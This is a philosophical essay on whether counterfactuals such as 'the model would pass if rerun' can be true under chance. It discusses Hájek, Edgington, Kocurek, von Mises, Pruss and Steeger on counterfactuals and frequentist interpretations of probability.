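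He also denies that "would" and "would very probably" mean nearly the same. Suppose a doctor tells your father that he would very probably survive if he took a pill, and he takes it and dies. The doctor may have told him the truth. If the doctor had said that he *would* survive, you would have a much stronger case in court. On Leitgeb's theory, even that unqualified statement could have been true, even though your father died. A vendor's promise that an agent would pass a customer's acceptance test could likewise have been true on this theory, even if the agent then took the test and failed.

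Another objection is that some counterfactuals may have no corresponding conditional chance. Hájek doubts that there is a definite chance that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't, because there are so many ways Oswald might not have done it. This objection matters less for reruns, where the weights and sampler settings fix the chances at each step. It would matter more for a claim such as "the model would have passed if its developers had cared more about safety".

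I think the doctor example is the most damaging to the use of "would" in testing. People who rely on a claim that a model would pass are counting on it to pass, and they will think the claim was wrong if the model fails.

### A standard that shifts

Hájek notes that in later work Leitgeb keeps both a threshold below 1 and Agglomeration by letting the truth of counterfactuals depend strongly on context. Jonathan Ichikawa, Karen Lewis and others also use context to defend ordinary counterfactuals. "It would pass" can be true when nobody is thinking about remote possibilities, but it becomes false once somebody mentions that the model could fail, because that raises the standard.

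Hájek compares this with a host who tells guests at a party that all the beer is in the fridge, meaning the beer for the party. If the guests later start talking about all the beer in the world, the host can still insist that the earlier remark was true. But people who say they would come down if they jumped, and then learn about quantum mechanics, tend to take back what they said. They think they overlooked something, which we would not expect if only the topic of conversation had changed.

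An appeal to context is more convincing for the plate that might fly off sideways than for the model. People can ignore the plate's tiny chance of doing so for their whole lives, but testers look for failures that happen once in a hundred runs, so they can't properly ignore that chance when they are discussing tests.

### Edgington: probability without truth

Dorothy Edgington (2008) argues in *Counterfactuals* that it is a mistake to look for a truth value here. Someone who says "If the model ran again, it would pass" is making a more or less confident judgement about whether it would pass, on the supposition that it runs again, rather than stating a fact. Edgington measures this confidence by a conditional probability. For a counterfactual, this is usually how likely the speaker thinks it was, at an earlier time, that the model would pass given that it ran again.

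If the speaker knows that the chance of passing was 0.99, the counterfactual has a probability of 0.99. Hájek suggests averaging when the speaker is unsure of the chance. If the chance is equally likely to have been 0.9 or 0.99, the counterfactual gets 0.945. Later events can also matter. In one of Edgington's examples, a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport tells the mechanic that she would be halfway to Paris by now if she had caught her plane. The mechanic, who has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that she would be dead. Similarly, if a website that an agent needed went down just before the planned rerun, the rerun would probably have failed, even if its chances had looked good an hour earlier.

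Edgington's view avoids the contradiction about the 299 reruns because it doesn't count a claim as true just because it is highly probable. Each rerun has a 0.99 probability of passing, "all of them would pass" has a probability of about 0.05, and the view adds nothing beyond these probabilities.

Hájek's main objection is that we can't use these numbers to guide bets, as we usually can with probabilities. Suppose nobody tossed a fair die at noon. Edgington would give a probability of 5/6 to "If it had been tossed, it would have landed higher than 1". But if that sentence has no truth value, a bet on it could never pay out. A bet on the result *given* a toss is off if there was no toss, so anyone who knows there was none would pay nothing for it. Edgington can say that 5/6 is the price someone should have paid just before noon. Hájek accepts that this may connect probability with betting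 closely enough, though he is not convinced.

He also points out that if a forecaster is well calibrated, 90% of the claims to which they give a probability of 0.9 are true. This is an important standard for judging probabilities, but it doesn't apply to claims that are never true or false. And if counterfactuals have no truth values, they are like questions and commands in that respect, and nobody would say that "Shut up!" has a probability of 0.3.

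Hájek raises a simpler objection in his longer paper, that some counterfactuals are plainly true. An example is "If the model ran again, it would run." Edgington could give this sentence a probability of 1, but most people would also call it true. Her account fits the 0.99 well, but it is hard to believe that this sentence and the claim about passing differ in probability yet both lack a truth value.

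### Kocurek's dilemma

In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Kocurek looks for the fault in the logic of Hájek's argument. He begins by showing that steps 2 and 3 cause trouble for everyone who accepts them, whether or not they think most counterfactuals are false. He considers two cases, one in which the sentence "The model will pass, and there is a chance that it won't" is a contradiction and one in which it isn't. The chance here is the chance at the time of speaking.

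If it isn't, then we can coherently suppose that the model passes while there is still a chance that it won't. On that supposition, it would pass and there would be a chance of its failing, because we supposed both. By step 2, it could therefore fail. But step 3 rules out that it would pass and could fail, so the supposition is incoherent.

Now suppose that the sentence is a contradiction. Then a pass rules out any chance of failure. Take an ordinary rerun that would have some chance of passing and some chance of failing. By step 2 it could pass, so it could also have no chance of failing. But we assumed that it would have some chance of failing, and by step 3 these claims can't both be true. So it is contradictory to say that a rerun would have some chance of each outcome, which is absurd. It would also ruin Hájek's explanation of why false counterfactuals are useful, because "it would have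 a 0.99 chance of passing" could never be true.

Hájek thinks the sentence is not a contradiction, so the first half of the dilemma applies to him directly. He holds that a claim about the chance of an outcome never contradicts a claim about whether the outcome happens. But if "it will pass" is consistent with "there is a chance that it won't", it is less obvious why "it would pass" should conflict with "there would be a chance that it didn't".

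### True and settled

To get out of the dilemma, Kocurek distinguishes being true from being settled. A claim is settled at a time if its chance at that time is 1. In the earlier example of the coin that lands heads on Friday, "it will land heads" was already true on Thursday but not yet settled. "The coin will land heads, and there is a chance it won't" can therefore be true but can never be settled. This fits how people talk about belief. It sounds fine to *think* that the coin will land heads and that there is a chance it won't, but wrong to be *certain* of both.

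An argument can be good in two different ways. It can preserve truth, so that whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Or it can preserve settled truth, so that whenever the premises are settled, the conclusion is settled. The inference from "it will pass" to "there is no chance that it won't" preserves settled truth but not truth. Kocurek argues that Hájek's reasoning fails on both standards, for different reasons:

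| Principle | Holds for truth? | Holds for settled truth? |
|---|---|---|
| If a rerun would have some chance of failing, it could fail | yes | yes |
| "It would pass" and "it could fail" exclude each other | no | yes |
| If a rerun would have some chance of failing, it is false that it would pass | no | no |

Step 3 is wrong if we ask about truth, because a rerun that would pass may still be one that could fail. If we ask about settled truth, steps 2 and 3 are right, but step 4 doesn't follow. "It would pass" and "it could fail" can't both be settled, so if it is settled that the model could fail, it is not settled that it would pass. This doesn't make it settled that "it would pass" is false.

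The distinction also answers the dilemma. If we ask about settled truth, "it could pass" doesn't imply "it could have had no chance of failing". If we ask about truth, and suppose that the model passes while there is a chance that it won't, it doesn't follow that both parts are true under that supposition. This second claim sounds strange, but Kocurek points out that such suppositions sound strange anyway.

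A sceptic could use the same distinction and still insist that "it would pass" means "it would pass with chance 1". Kocurek thinks this is the best version of scepticism, but that it conflicts with how confident people reasonably are. It seems right to be 0.999999 confident that the model with a 0.99 chance of passing would pass at least once if it ran three more times. But nobody should have any confidence that it would have a 100% chance of passing at least once, because it clearly wouldn't. If the two sentences meant the same, we would have to be equally confident of both. Hájek could reply that the 0.999999 is really confidence in the nearby claim about chance, but he would then have to say that people regularly mistake what they are confident about.

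Kocurek's own theory starts from Stalnaker's idea that each possible world has a single nearest world where the model runs again. Kocurek moves each world's probability to that nearest world. For the model in the example, 0.99 of the probability ends up on worlds where the rerun passes. "It would pass if it ran again" then has a 0.99 chance of being true, and "it would have a 0.99 chance of passing" is simply true. The theory includes conditional excluded middle, so either the model would pass or it would fail, but neither is settled.

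### Reruns and the future

Kocurek concludes that claims about chancy reruns are like claims about the future. If tomorrow's run is chancy, "The model will pass tomorrow" isn't settled today, but that doesn't make it false.

Hájek's answer, which Kocurek quotes, is that claims about the future "all face their moment of reckoning". Tomorrow's run will either pass or fail, but a rerun that never happens has no outcome, so the claim that the model would have passed will never be settled. Kocurek accepts that this difference is real, but doubts that it shows why chance should make the counterfactual false.

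I think Kocurek is right about that, but the difference weakens the comparison with the future. No later event can make "it would have passed" true of a rerun that never happens. On Kocurek's theory, its truth depends on which possible world containing the rerun is nearest, but the chances don't determine whether the model passes or fails in that world. So the theory needs either primitive counterfacts or a choice of nearest world that the facts don't settle. Without one of these, it explains how the claim could be true but provides nothing that makes it true.

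The fact that the rerun never happens doesn't help Hájek show that the claim is false, either. Suppose an engineer says "If we ran it again, it would pass", and her team then runs the model and it passes. Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories both imply that she was right, and most people would agree. Hájek doubts that such a claim is true whenever its "if" part and its "would" part are both true. He cites the 1989 Australian Rules football final, in which Geelong outplayed Hawthorn in the last quarter but Hawthorn still won. It sounds wrong to say that if Geelong had outplayed Hawthorn in the last quarter, Hawthorn would have won. But his argument from chance applies equally to the engineer's claim and to a claim about a rerun that never happens, since her model could have failed too. If she was right, then a chance of failure is not enough to make "it would pass" false.

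## Do frequency accounts say what would happen in an endless series of reruns?

If a rerun never happens, no obvious fact determines whether the model would have passed. It seems easier to say what would have happened over many reruns. Most people wouldn't guess how a single coin toss that never happened would have landed, but they would readily say that about half of a million tosses would have been heads. Frequency accounts of probability build on this intuition. They define a model's chance of passing as its pass rate, and the boldest version uses the rate the model would have in an endless series of runs that nobody makes. If that series would have had a definite pass rate, then some claims about reruns that never happen are true.

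### Counting only the runs that took place

According to finite frequentism, the probability of an outcome is its share of the trials actually run. If a model has taken a test *n* times and passed *k* times, its chance of passing is, by definition, *k*/*n*. John Venn defended a version of this view in the nineteenth century. The view is appealing because it lets us find probabilities by counting.

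The results are strange when there are few runs. A model that has run once has a pass chance of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. So the model in the original example, which passed its only run, can't have had a 0.9 chance of passing. After ten runs, the pass chance has to be a multiple of 0.1. A chance of 0.95 first becomes possible at the twentieth run, although the model doesn't change between the tenth run and the twentieth. A model that has never run on the test has no pass chance.

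*“Mises Redux” — Redux* (Hájek 1996) collects fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* (Pruss 2012) mentions a mathematical problem with the view. A finite series can only yield fractions, but quantum physics has probabilities that no fraction equals. The softmax formula also gives such probabilities. In the textbook example, the 0.44 for "all" is rounded from a number whose decimals never end or repeat.

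The definition also makes the gambler's fallacy good reasoning. Suppose a model makes exactly ten runs, and someone who knows that its pass chance is 0.9 sees the first nine pass. That person can deduce that the tenth will fail, because otherwise the share of passes would be 1. On any ordinary understanding of a 0.9 chance, the tenth run is as likely to pass as the others were. Ten independent runs with that chance produce exactly nine passes only about 39% of the time, but a finite frequentist has to say that they always do.

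Finite frequentism also gives no help with the reruns that nobody makes, since it counts only the runs that somebody did make.

### The series that never ends

All these problems shrink as the number of runs grows, so frequentists turned to hypothetical series longer than anyone could run. They made the series endless because only an endless series can give the exact chance. If the chance is 0.9, a share of exactly 0.9 becomes less likely as a finite series gets longer, so a definition that identifies the chance with the share in even a billion hypothetical runs would almost certainly get it slightly wrong.

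Hypothetical frequentism therefore defines a probability by what would happen if the trials went on for ever. Its best-known defenders were Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises. To state it for a model, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if run number *i* passes and 0 if it fails. The pass rate after *n* runs is

Rₙ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

The model's pass chance is *p* if and only if the pass rate Rₙ would approach *p* as its limit were the model to run infinitely many times under the same conditions. For any margin, however small, there would then be a point in the series after which the pass rate stays within that margin of *p*. If the limit is 0.9 and the margin is 0.001, the rate must stay between 0.899 and 0.901 after some run.

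The model that ran once and passed can now have a 0.9 chance of passing, because under this definition the chance depends on the runs it would have made. Chances can also be irrational numbers.

Von Mises wanted more than a limit. A series that goes pass, fail, pass, fail for ever has a limiting pass rate of ½, but there is nothing chancy about it, and anyone who bet on a pass in every odd-numbered run would always win. He reserved the word "collective" for series that satisfy two axioms:

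- **Convergence.** The share of each outcome approaches a limit.
- **Randomness.** The limit is the same in every endless subseries that a gambler could pick out with a rule. The rule may use a run's position in the series and the results of earlier runs, but not the result of the run itself.

His own illustration was roulette at Monte Carlo. Someone who bets on red only in games whose number is the square of a prime will see red in the same proportion of bets as someone who bets on red every time. Waiting for fifteen games without a zero before betting on zero doesn't help either. Similarly, if a model's reruns form a collective with a limit of 0.9, a tester who counts only every seventh run, or only the runs that follow two failures, will also find a limit of 0.9.

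The axiom of randomness needs a restriction on what counts as a rule. In any series with endlessly many passes, some list of positions contains only passes. If a gambler could use that list as a rule, no series with a limit between 0 and 1 would be a collective. Alonzo Church proposed in 1940 allowing only rules that a computer could carry out. Collectives can still look odd under this restriction. Jean Ville had shown in 1939 that a series can satisfy both axioms with a limit of ½ even though its running share of passes never falls below ½.

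### Why the endless series looks safer than the next rerun

A frequentist can agree with Jeffrey that there is no fact about whether the next rerun would have passed. There may also be no fact about which results an endless series would have contained, or in what order. In one of the nearest worlds the series begins pass, pass, fail, and in another it begins with a failure.

The frequentist's best claim is that the pass rate is still the same in all these worlds. If it approaches 0.9 in every nearest world where the model runs for ever, then "the pass rate would approach 0.9" is true on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's. On Stalnaker's theory, each admissible choice of nearest world gives a different list of results, so "the next rerun would have passed" is indeterminate. But if the pass rate has the same limit in every list, the claim about the limit is true on every choice.

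This would help anyone who wants facts about unperformed reruns without primitive counterfacts. It would also explain why people are much more comfortable talking about a million tosses than about the 41st. But it depends on the claim that *every* nearest world has the same limit, and in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, Hájek gives several reasons to doubt that.

### A very long way from here

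Some of Hájek's arguments concern how far the endless series is from anything real. Running a model forever would take endless time and electricity. A universe that could supply them would differ from ours in its laws or in what it contains, and it is hard to say which such universe is closest to ours. Hájek finds it bizarre that the chance of an ordinary coin toss should depend on what happens in such a universe.

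A language model suits this thought experiment better than a coin. A coin would wear down after enough tosses, which might change its chance of heads. A model's weights are numbers that a computer can copy exactly, so the billionth run can use the same model as the first. No computer could run forever, but physicists reason usefully about frictionless surfaces, which don't exist either. So the claim that "the pass rate would approach 0.9" could be true even though an endless series is unrealistic. It is still an unlikely explanation of why this model, on this machine, has a 0.9 chance of passing this afternoon. It is more natural to explain the rate in the series by the chance of passing on each run.

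Hájek also accuses hypothetical frequentists of abandoning the empiricism that made frequencies attractive. A limit doesn't depend on any finite part of a series. If you replaced the first million results with failures, the pass rate would start at 0 and take a long time to recover, but its limit would still be 0.9. So no finite number of observed runs can contradict a claim about the limit. For the same reason, even someone who knew the limit couldn't deduce anything about the next rerun, or the next million.

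### Which order?

The limiting pass rate of an endless series also depends on the order of its results. A series with a limiting pass rate of 0.9 contains infinitely many passes and infinitely many failures. They can be reordered so that the first pass is followed by the first failure, then the second pass, the second failure, and so on. The new list contains every run exactly once, with its result unchanged, but its limiting pass rate is ½. Listing two passes for each failure would give ⅔, and other orderings give any limit from 0 to 1, or none.

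A frequentist could reply that runs have a natural order, the order in which they happen. Hájek answers with a coin tossed on a train that moves back and forth along a west-east track. The tosses can be ordered by time or by position from west to east, and the share of heads could approach ⅔ in one order and ½ in the other. The frequentist would then have to explain why the order in time should decide the coin's chance of heads.

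Testers face a mild form of this problem when they run many copies of a model in parallel. They could list the runs by starting time or by finishing time, and the second list may put failures later, because hard problems may take longer and fail more often. The limiting frequency is the same for both lists as long as no run moves more than some fixed number of places between them. But if a provider started infinitely many copies at the same moment, the starting times would give no order.

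The train example is a problem for the definition, because a model's pass chance shouldn't depend on how somebody lists its runs. It is less of a problem for the counterfactual, because an engineer can specify the order. She can say that if the model ran again and again, the pass rate, counted in the order the runs happened, would approach 0.9. If the runs are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of passing, then any order fixed without looking at the results gives a limit of 0.9 with probability 1. The two orders on the train could give different limits only if the results happened to line up with the train's movements, which has probability 0. So whether the example threatens the engineer's claim depends on how she should treat outcomes that are possible but have probability 0.

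### A rate that never settles

An endless series need not have a limiting pass rate. One of Hájek's examples, put in terms of passes and failures, is one pass, one failure, two passes, two failures, four passes, four failures, and so on, with the number of each doubling every time.

| Block just finished | Runs so far | Passes so far | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 failure | 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
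| 2 passes | 4 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 2 failures | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 4 passes | 10 | 7 | 0.700 |
| 4 failures | 14 | 7 | 0.500 |
| 8 passes | 22 | 15 | 0.682 |
| 8 failures | 30 | 15 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 passes | 3,070 | 2,047 | 0.667 |

After each block of failures the rate is exactly ½. After a block of 2ⁿ passes it is

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (3 × 2ⁿ − 2),

which gets closer and closer to ⅔. The swings take longer each time, but they never become smaller than the gap between ½ and ⅔, so there is no limit. If this is what would have happened, a hypothetical frequentist has to say that the model has no pass chance.

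It seems that a chancy sampler could produce the series, because each run in it either passes or fails, and each result had some chance of happening whatever happened on earlier runs.

Bruno de Finetti pointed out that even when every outcome's frequency has a limit, the limits can break the standard axioms of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov laid down in 1933. One axiom says that if you divide the possibilities into a list of separate cases, even an endless list, the probabilities of the cases must add up to the probability of the whole. Suppose a model runs forever and never writes the same text twice. Each text has a limiting frequency of 0, because it appears at most once. The frequency of writing some text or other is 1, but the limiting frequencies of the individual texts add up to 0.

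A similar difficulty affects tests with two requirements. Suppose that an agent gets the right answer on every odd-numbered run and on no others. Suppose also that the series is made up of blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and that the agent finishes on time only on odd-numbered runs in one block, only on even-numbered runs in the next, and so on. In the limit, the agent is right half the time and on time half the time, but the share of runs on which it is both keeps swinging between about ⅙ and ⅓. A frequency definition therefore gives a probability for being right and for being on time, but not for being both.

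Pruss shows how a frequentist can avoid such results. He considers trials that produce a number, such as a score, and asks whether some ordinary probability distribution matches the limiting frequency of *every* interval of numbers. If one does, it is the only one, and Pruss uses it to define all the probabilities, including those of complicated sets whose own frequencies might cause problems. If none does, the series defines no probabilities. This is the case for the model that never repeats itself, if each possible text is assigned a whole number. Pruss thinks that fourteen of Hájek's fifteen arguments are strong against the standard definition, and that his version fully or partly escapes six of them. His version helps frequentism satisfy the probability axioms, but a series may still have no limiting frequencies or the wrong ones.

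### A rate that settles in the wrong place

The pass rate could also approach a limit other than 0.9. A model with a 0.9 chance of passing could pass every time, making the limit 1. It could also fail every time, or produce a patternless series in which 70% of the runs pass.

Every particular endless series of results is as improbable as the endless series of passes, so improbability alone is no reason to dismiss that one. The probability that the first *n* results follow any given list shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. For a model with a 0.9 chance of passing each run, the most probable single list at every length is the one with no failures. The probability of ten passes in a row is about 0.349, while the probability of nine passes and a failure on, say, the fourth run is about 0.039. Lists with a pass rate near 0.9 are more probable as a group only because there are so many of them.

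If the pass rate could approach 1, then a hypothetical frequentist seems committed to saying that the model could have had a different pass chance just because of how its runs turned out. Someone who believes in chances can say that the model had a 0.9 chance of passing each time and was endlessly lucky, but the frequency definition makes that description contradictory. The same problem arises with ten runs, and the endless series was supposed to solve it.

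### What would keep the limit at 0.9?

Frequentists need a reason to exclude the abnormal series from the nearest worlds. One suggestion is that these series are too unlike what really happens, since coins in our world don't land heads forever and models that sometimes fail don't suddenly stop failing.

Hájek tests the suggestion on a coin that has landed heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses. If the nearest endless series is the one that most resembles the actual tosses, its share of heads should approach 0.471. Yet the coin may well be fair, since a fair coin's count of heads is at least 29 away from 500 about one time in fourteen. For the model that ran once and passed, the same standard would favour a series whose pass rate approaches 1. Hypothetical frequentism would then give the same answers as finite frequentism, which it was meant to replace. Lewis's ranking also gives little or no weight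 to approximate likeness between the imagined runs and the real one.

A frequentist might answer that the nearest worlds are those with the same weights, prompt and sampler, whatever their results. That is sensible, but every series in which the frequency doesn't converge to 0.9 is also possible with that set-up. To exclude those series, the frequentist would have to add that the nearest worlds are the ones whose results fit a 0.9 chance. That would be circular, because the definition was supposed to explain what a 0.9 chance is.

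The reply that frequentists most often give comes from mathematics. For independent runs that each have a pass chance *p*, the strong law of large numbers states that

P( Rₙ approaches p as n grows without end ) = 1.

Spanos (2011), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, bases a frequentist interpretation of probability on this theorem. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to von Mises's version, which doesn't fit the way statisticians reason with models. Pruss also relies on the theorem. He proves that a series of independent repetitions of the same trial will, with probability 1, have limiting frequencies that match the original probabilities. He thinks a frequentist can accept that some series have no limiting frequency or the wrong one, because such series have probability 0.

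"With probability 1" is weaker than "certainly". Suppose each set of endless lists of passes and failures has a size, and all the lists together have size 1. For a model with a 0.9 chance of passing, the lists that begin with a pass have size 0.9, and those that begin with two passes have size 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By the strong law, the lists whose pass rate approaches 0.9 have size 1. The remaining lists have size 0, but there are infinitely many of them. Similarly, each point on a line has length 0, yet a dart that hits the line must land on one.

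Hájek objects that the theorem is about a probability, which a hypothetical frequentist must also explain. By the frequentist's definition, saying that the limit is 0.9 with probability 1 means that if the entire endless series were repeated endlessly many times, the share of series with a limit of 0.9 would approach 1. But the strong law guarantees this only with probability 1, so the frequentist has to imagine repeating the whole collection of series, and so on without end. The frequentist never reaches a fact about frequencies that doesn't rest on a further probability. Even a limiting share of 1 wouldn't exclude exceptions. If series number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on all had the wrong limit, the share with the right limit would still approach 1.

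The theorem also assumes that each run has a chance of passing and that the runs are independent. Someone who already believes this can use the theorem to predict the limiting frequency, but not to define the chance.

### Size instead of probability

Wilhelm (2025) may offer a way to stop the regress. In *Typicality First*, he argues that when scientists apply the strong law to coins and other physical systems, the 1 in the law is best understood as a size, not a probability. A property is typical of a set if nearly all of the set has it, by some suitable measure of size. On this reading of the strong law, a limit of 0.9 is typical of the possible series. Wilhelm insists that "typical" isn't another word for "highly probable". If he is right, the frequentist can use the law without having to explain a second probability.

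In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) builds a frequency account on the same idea. On this account, probabilities come from the statistical behaviour that a physical theory implies for almost all initial conditions, roughly as gases spread out from almost all arrangements of their molecules. Like Pruss, Hubert has to accept some exceptions, because the behaviour does not follow from every initial condition.

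It is hard to say which measure of size is suitable. For a fair coin, the series that begin with heads have a total size of ½. Wilhelm points out that a coin with a ⅔ chance of heads needs a different measure, which gives those series a total size of ⅔. Under the fair-coin measure, the series with a pass rate approaching 0.9 have a total size of 0, so a model that passed 90% of the time would be atypical. The measure that makes 0.9 typical must therefore already give a size of 0.9 to the series that begin with a pass.

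Wilhelm gives two possible reasons for choosing one measure over another. The first is that, for a tossed coin, almost any reasonable spread of starting speeds and spins leads, through the mechanics of the toss, to the same measure. He says this only works for systems that meet certain conditions. It would help little with a sampler that draws on quantum noise if there are no hidden starting conditions, as on the common interpretation of quantum mechanics. The second possible reason is that there may be basic physical facts about the sizes of sets of possible series, and that these facts differ from coin to coin.

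Those facts would stop the regress, but they would also explain the chances, which frequencies were supposed to do. Two models with pass chances of 0.9 and 0.8 have the same possible lists of passes and failures. If the models differ because the set of lists that begin with a pass has a size of 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, then that difference in size explains the difference in chance, and the endless series of reruns explains nothing. This is a large concession for a frequentist, but Wilhelm has no reason to mind, because he is interpreting a theorem and not defending frequentism.

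### Only collectives

The remaining reply is von Mises's own, that only collectives have probabilities. A frequentist who accepts this can ignore the series with doubling blocks, because it has no limit and so isn't a collective. They can also ignore the series that alternates between pass and fail, which isn't a collective either.

Hájek objects that restricting what counts as a "probability" has no effect on what the runs would do. A fair coin could produce a series that isn't a collective, and the frequentist would then have to say that heads had no defined probability for that coin. Someone who says that the reruns *would* form a collective makes another claim about the endless series, which needs as much support as the claim about its limit.

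Von Mises's axioms exclude series whose pass rate never settles, but they allow series whose pass rate settles on the wrong value. An endless series of passes satisfies both axioms, because its pass rate has a limit of 1 and every rule for picking out runs gives a subseries with the same limit. It therefore counts as a collective, as do suitably disorderly series with a limit of 0.7.

### Does "might not" exclude "would" here too?

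Hypothetical frequentism fails as a definition of a pass chance. It makes the chance depend on how somebody orders the runs, and we can't determine which endless series are nearest without using the chance we are trying to define. *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations* (Steeger 2022) retains limiting frequencies only as inexact descriptions.

The counterfactual is much easier to defend. Someone who thinks that a pass chance is a propensity, for example, can accept everything above about orders, axioms and the regress, and still say that the pass rate would approach 0.9 if the model ran forever. Only Hájek's points about missing and wrong limits count against this claim, and they rely on a principle from his argument about single outcomes. By that principle, because the pass rate might not approach 0.9, it is false that it would.

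That argument was easier to accept for one rerun, where a model with a 0.99 chance of passing might fail because it has a 0.01 chance of failing. In an endless series, the chance that the frequency of passes has no limit, or the wrong limit, is 0. Hájek can conclude that the frequency might not approach 0.9 only if he also assumes that an outcome with a chance of 0 might happen. He has some support for this, since whichever exact series came about would have had a chance of 0 beforehand. But this only shows that *some* outcomes with a chance of 0 might happen, not that an endless string of failures is one of them.

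If a defender of the long-run claim says that "would" requires a chance of 1, the claim about the limit meets that standard and the contradiction about 299 reruns is avoided, but a new contradiction arises. For any exact list of results, the chance that the endless series would match it is 0, so by this standard the series would *not* match it. If we may combine all these claims, as the simple nearest-worlds condition allows, it follows that the series would match no list, although it has to match one. Combining two of the claims, or even an endless sequence of them, causes no contradiction. Combining all of them does, because there are more lists of results than there are whole numbers.

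A more careful defender can instead rank the worlds using statistical tests for whether a series looks as though it came from independent runs with a 0.9 chance. A world counts as further away if its series fails any such test that a computer could carry out. The series that fail none of these tests have a total probability of 1, and the pass rate approaches 0.9 in all of them. Endless passes and doubling blocks are then too far away to matter, while plenty of nearby series remain, so the contradiction doesn't arise. A sceptic can still ask why a disorderly series should be nearer than an endless string of passes, since a list of nothing but passes is the most probable list of any given length. The best answer is that a world with a disorderly series fits the chances better as a whole, even though no single result in the string of passes conflicts with them.

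Kocurek's distinction between truth and settled truth leads to much the same conclusion by different reasoning. On his theory, "the pass rate would approach 0.9" is settled because it has a chance of 1, while "the next rerun would pass" is not settled because its chance is 0.9.

Both defences assume a chance of 0.9. The tests are for finding series that fit that chance, and Kocurek's calculation begins with it. An engineer who already has grounds for believing in that chance can use either defence to say what would happen in an endless series of reruns. A hypothetical frequentist can't, because on that view the model's chance depends on what would happen in that series.

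## What could make a pass chance true, if not an endless series?

An endless series of reruns can't explain why a model has a 0.9 chance of passing, so a frequentist who wants to keep the 0.9 needs another explanation. Steeger proposes keeping the limit but dropping the series, based on a distinction that Norton (2012) drew for physics in *Approximation and Idealization*. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied, while an idealization is another system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the one being studied.

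A sphere of radius *r* has a surface area of 4πr² and a volume of 4πr³/3, so its ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r. As the radius grows, the ratio approaches 0. That makes 0 a good approximation for any very large sphere, but it is not the exact ratio of any sphere, because there is no infinite sphere.

Stretching a sphere of radius 1 along one axis produces an ellipsoid whose tips are a distance *a* from its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3, and as *a* grows its surface area gets close to π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. This time the stretching does lead to an infinite object, an endless cylinder. But the ratio calculated from longer and longer pieces of that cylinder approaches 2. The limit of 2.36 describes long ellipsoids well, while the infinite cylinder gives the wrong ratio for them.

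Steeger thinks frequentists are mistaken to study the endless series of runs itself. A limiting pass rate of 0.9 may describe a thousand runs very well, even if an endless series is too strange for us to learn anything about the model from it.

### Describing the runs that took place

On Steeger's definition, a result has probability *p* in a finite set of trials if and only if *p* is the result's limiting frequency in an endless mathematical sequence that represents the trials, and *p* is close enough to its frequency in the trials that took place. The sequence has to satisfy von Mises's axiom of convergence but does not have to satisfy his axiom of randomness. Somebody has to choose an error tolerance to set how close is close enough. With a tolerance of 0.03, a pass chance of 0.9 is correct for a model that passed 912 of its 1,000 runs and incorrect for one that passed 850.

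A smaller tolerance can require a different number. Most people call an ordinary coin fair, and a probability of ½ fits its tosses if the tolerance is 0.05. But Persi Diaconis and colleagues argued in 2007 that a tossed coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time. Someone who wants to predict that result with a tolerance below 0.01 needs 0.51 instead of ½, and also needs a great many tosses. The typical distance between the frequency in *N* independent trials and the probability *p* is about

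σ = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

σ is 0.001 after 250,000 tosses, roughly the number that Diaconis and colleagues thought necessary to detect the bias. For a model with a 0.9 chance of passing, σ is 0.03 after 100 runs and 0.003 after 10,000.

Most of Hájek's objections to the endless series don't affect this definition. Reordering a thousand runs leaves their pass rate unchanged. Missing or wrong limits don't matter either, because a statistician picks an endless mathematical sequence with a suitable limit, and nobody has to claim that the model would have produced it. The standard axioms of probability also follow, as approximate laws about finite frequencies. For instance, the shares of passes and failures always add up to 1, so their limits do too.

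The definition achieves this because it involves only a modest claim. Hájek complained that frequentists try to explain chances by long-run frequencies, when chances should explain the frequencies. Steeger answers that the account only describes a model's pass rate if the rate is stable, and doesn't try to explain the stability. Other descriptions are possible, since 0.9001 fits a thousand runs as well as 0.9 does, and only convention favours the rounder number.

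The definition works poorly when there are few runs. The model in the original example ran once and passed, so its pass rate is 1, which differs from 0.9 by more than a tolerance of 0.05. Taken literally, the definition is no better than finite frequentism for a model that ran once or not at all.

Steeger considers a similar case, a coin that somebody tosses once and then destroys. We are justified in calling the coin fair if we believe that about half the tosses would have been heads had someone tossed it a large but finite number of times. Physicists reason similarly when they work out the properties of a single gas by imagining a large collection of gases like it. By this standard, a pass chance of 0.9 suits the model if its pass rate would have been close to 0.9 over, say, a thousand runs.

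But that is another claim about runs that nobody made, and it is harder to defend than the claim about an endless series. If the model has a 0.9 chance of passing each run, its pass rate over a thousand runs has about a 0.999 chance of falling within 0.03 of 0.9. If a small chance of failure makes "it would pass" false, then the small chance of falling outside that range also counts against the claim about a thousand runs. A defender of the endless series could at least say that the chance of a wrong limit was 0.

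Something also has to make the claim about a thousand runs true. Steeger suggests in a footnote that propensities could do this. That may well be right, but then the propensity is what gives the model its 0.9 chance when it has run only once. The approximation account works best for what testers report after many runs, the case it was designed for.

### A series with an infinite last run

Hájek himself tried to repair frequentism with what he calls hyper-hypothetical frequentism. It defines a probability as the frequency in a "hyperfinite" series, whose length *N* is an infinitely large whole number. Such numbers come from nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that adds them to the ordinary whole numbers. It also adds infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

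Such a series behaves in many ways like a finite one. It has a last run, and if *K* of its *N* runs pass, its pass rate is *K*/*N*. It always has a pass rate, because nothing has to converge, and reordering the runs doesn't change that rate. In the series of doubling blocks of passes and failures, for example, the pass rate is whatever it has reached at run *N*.

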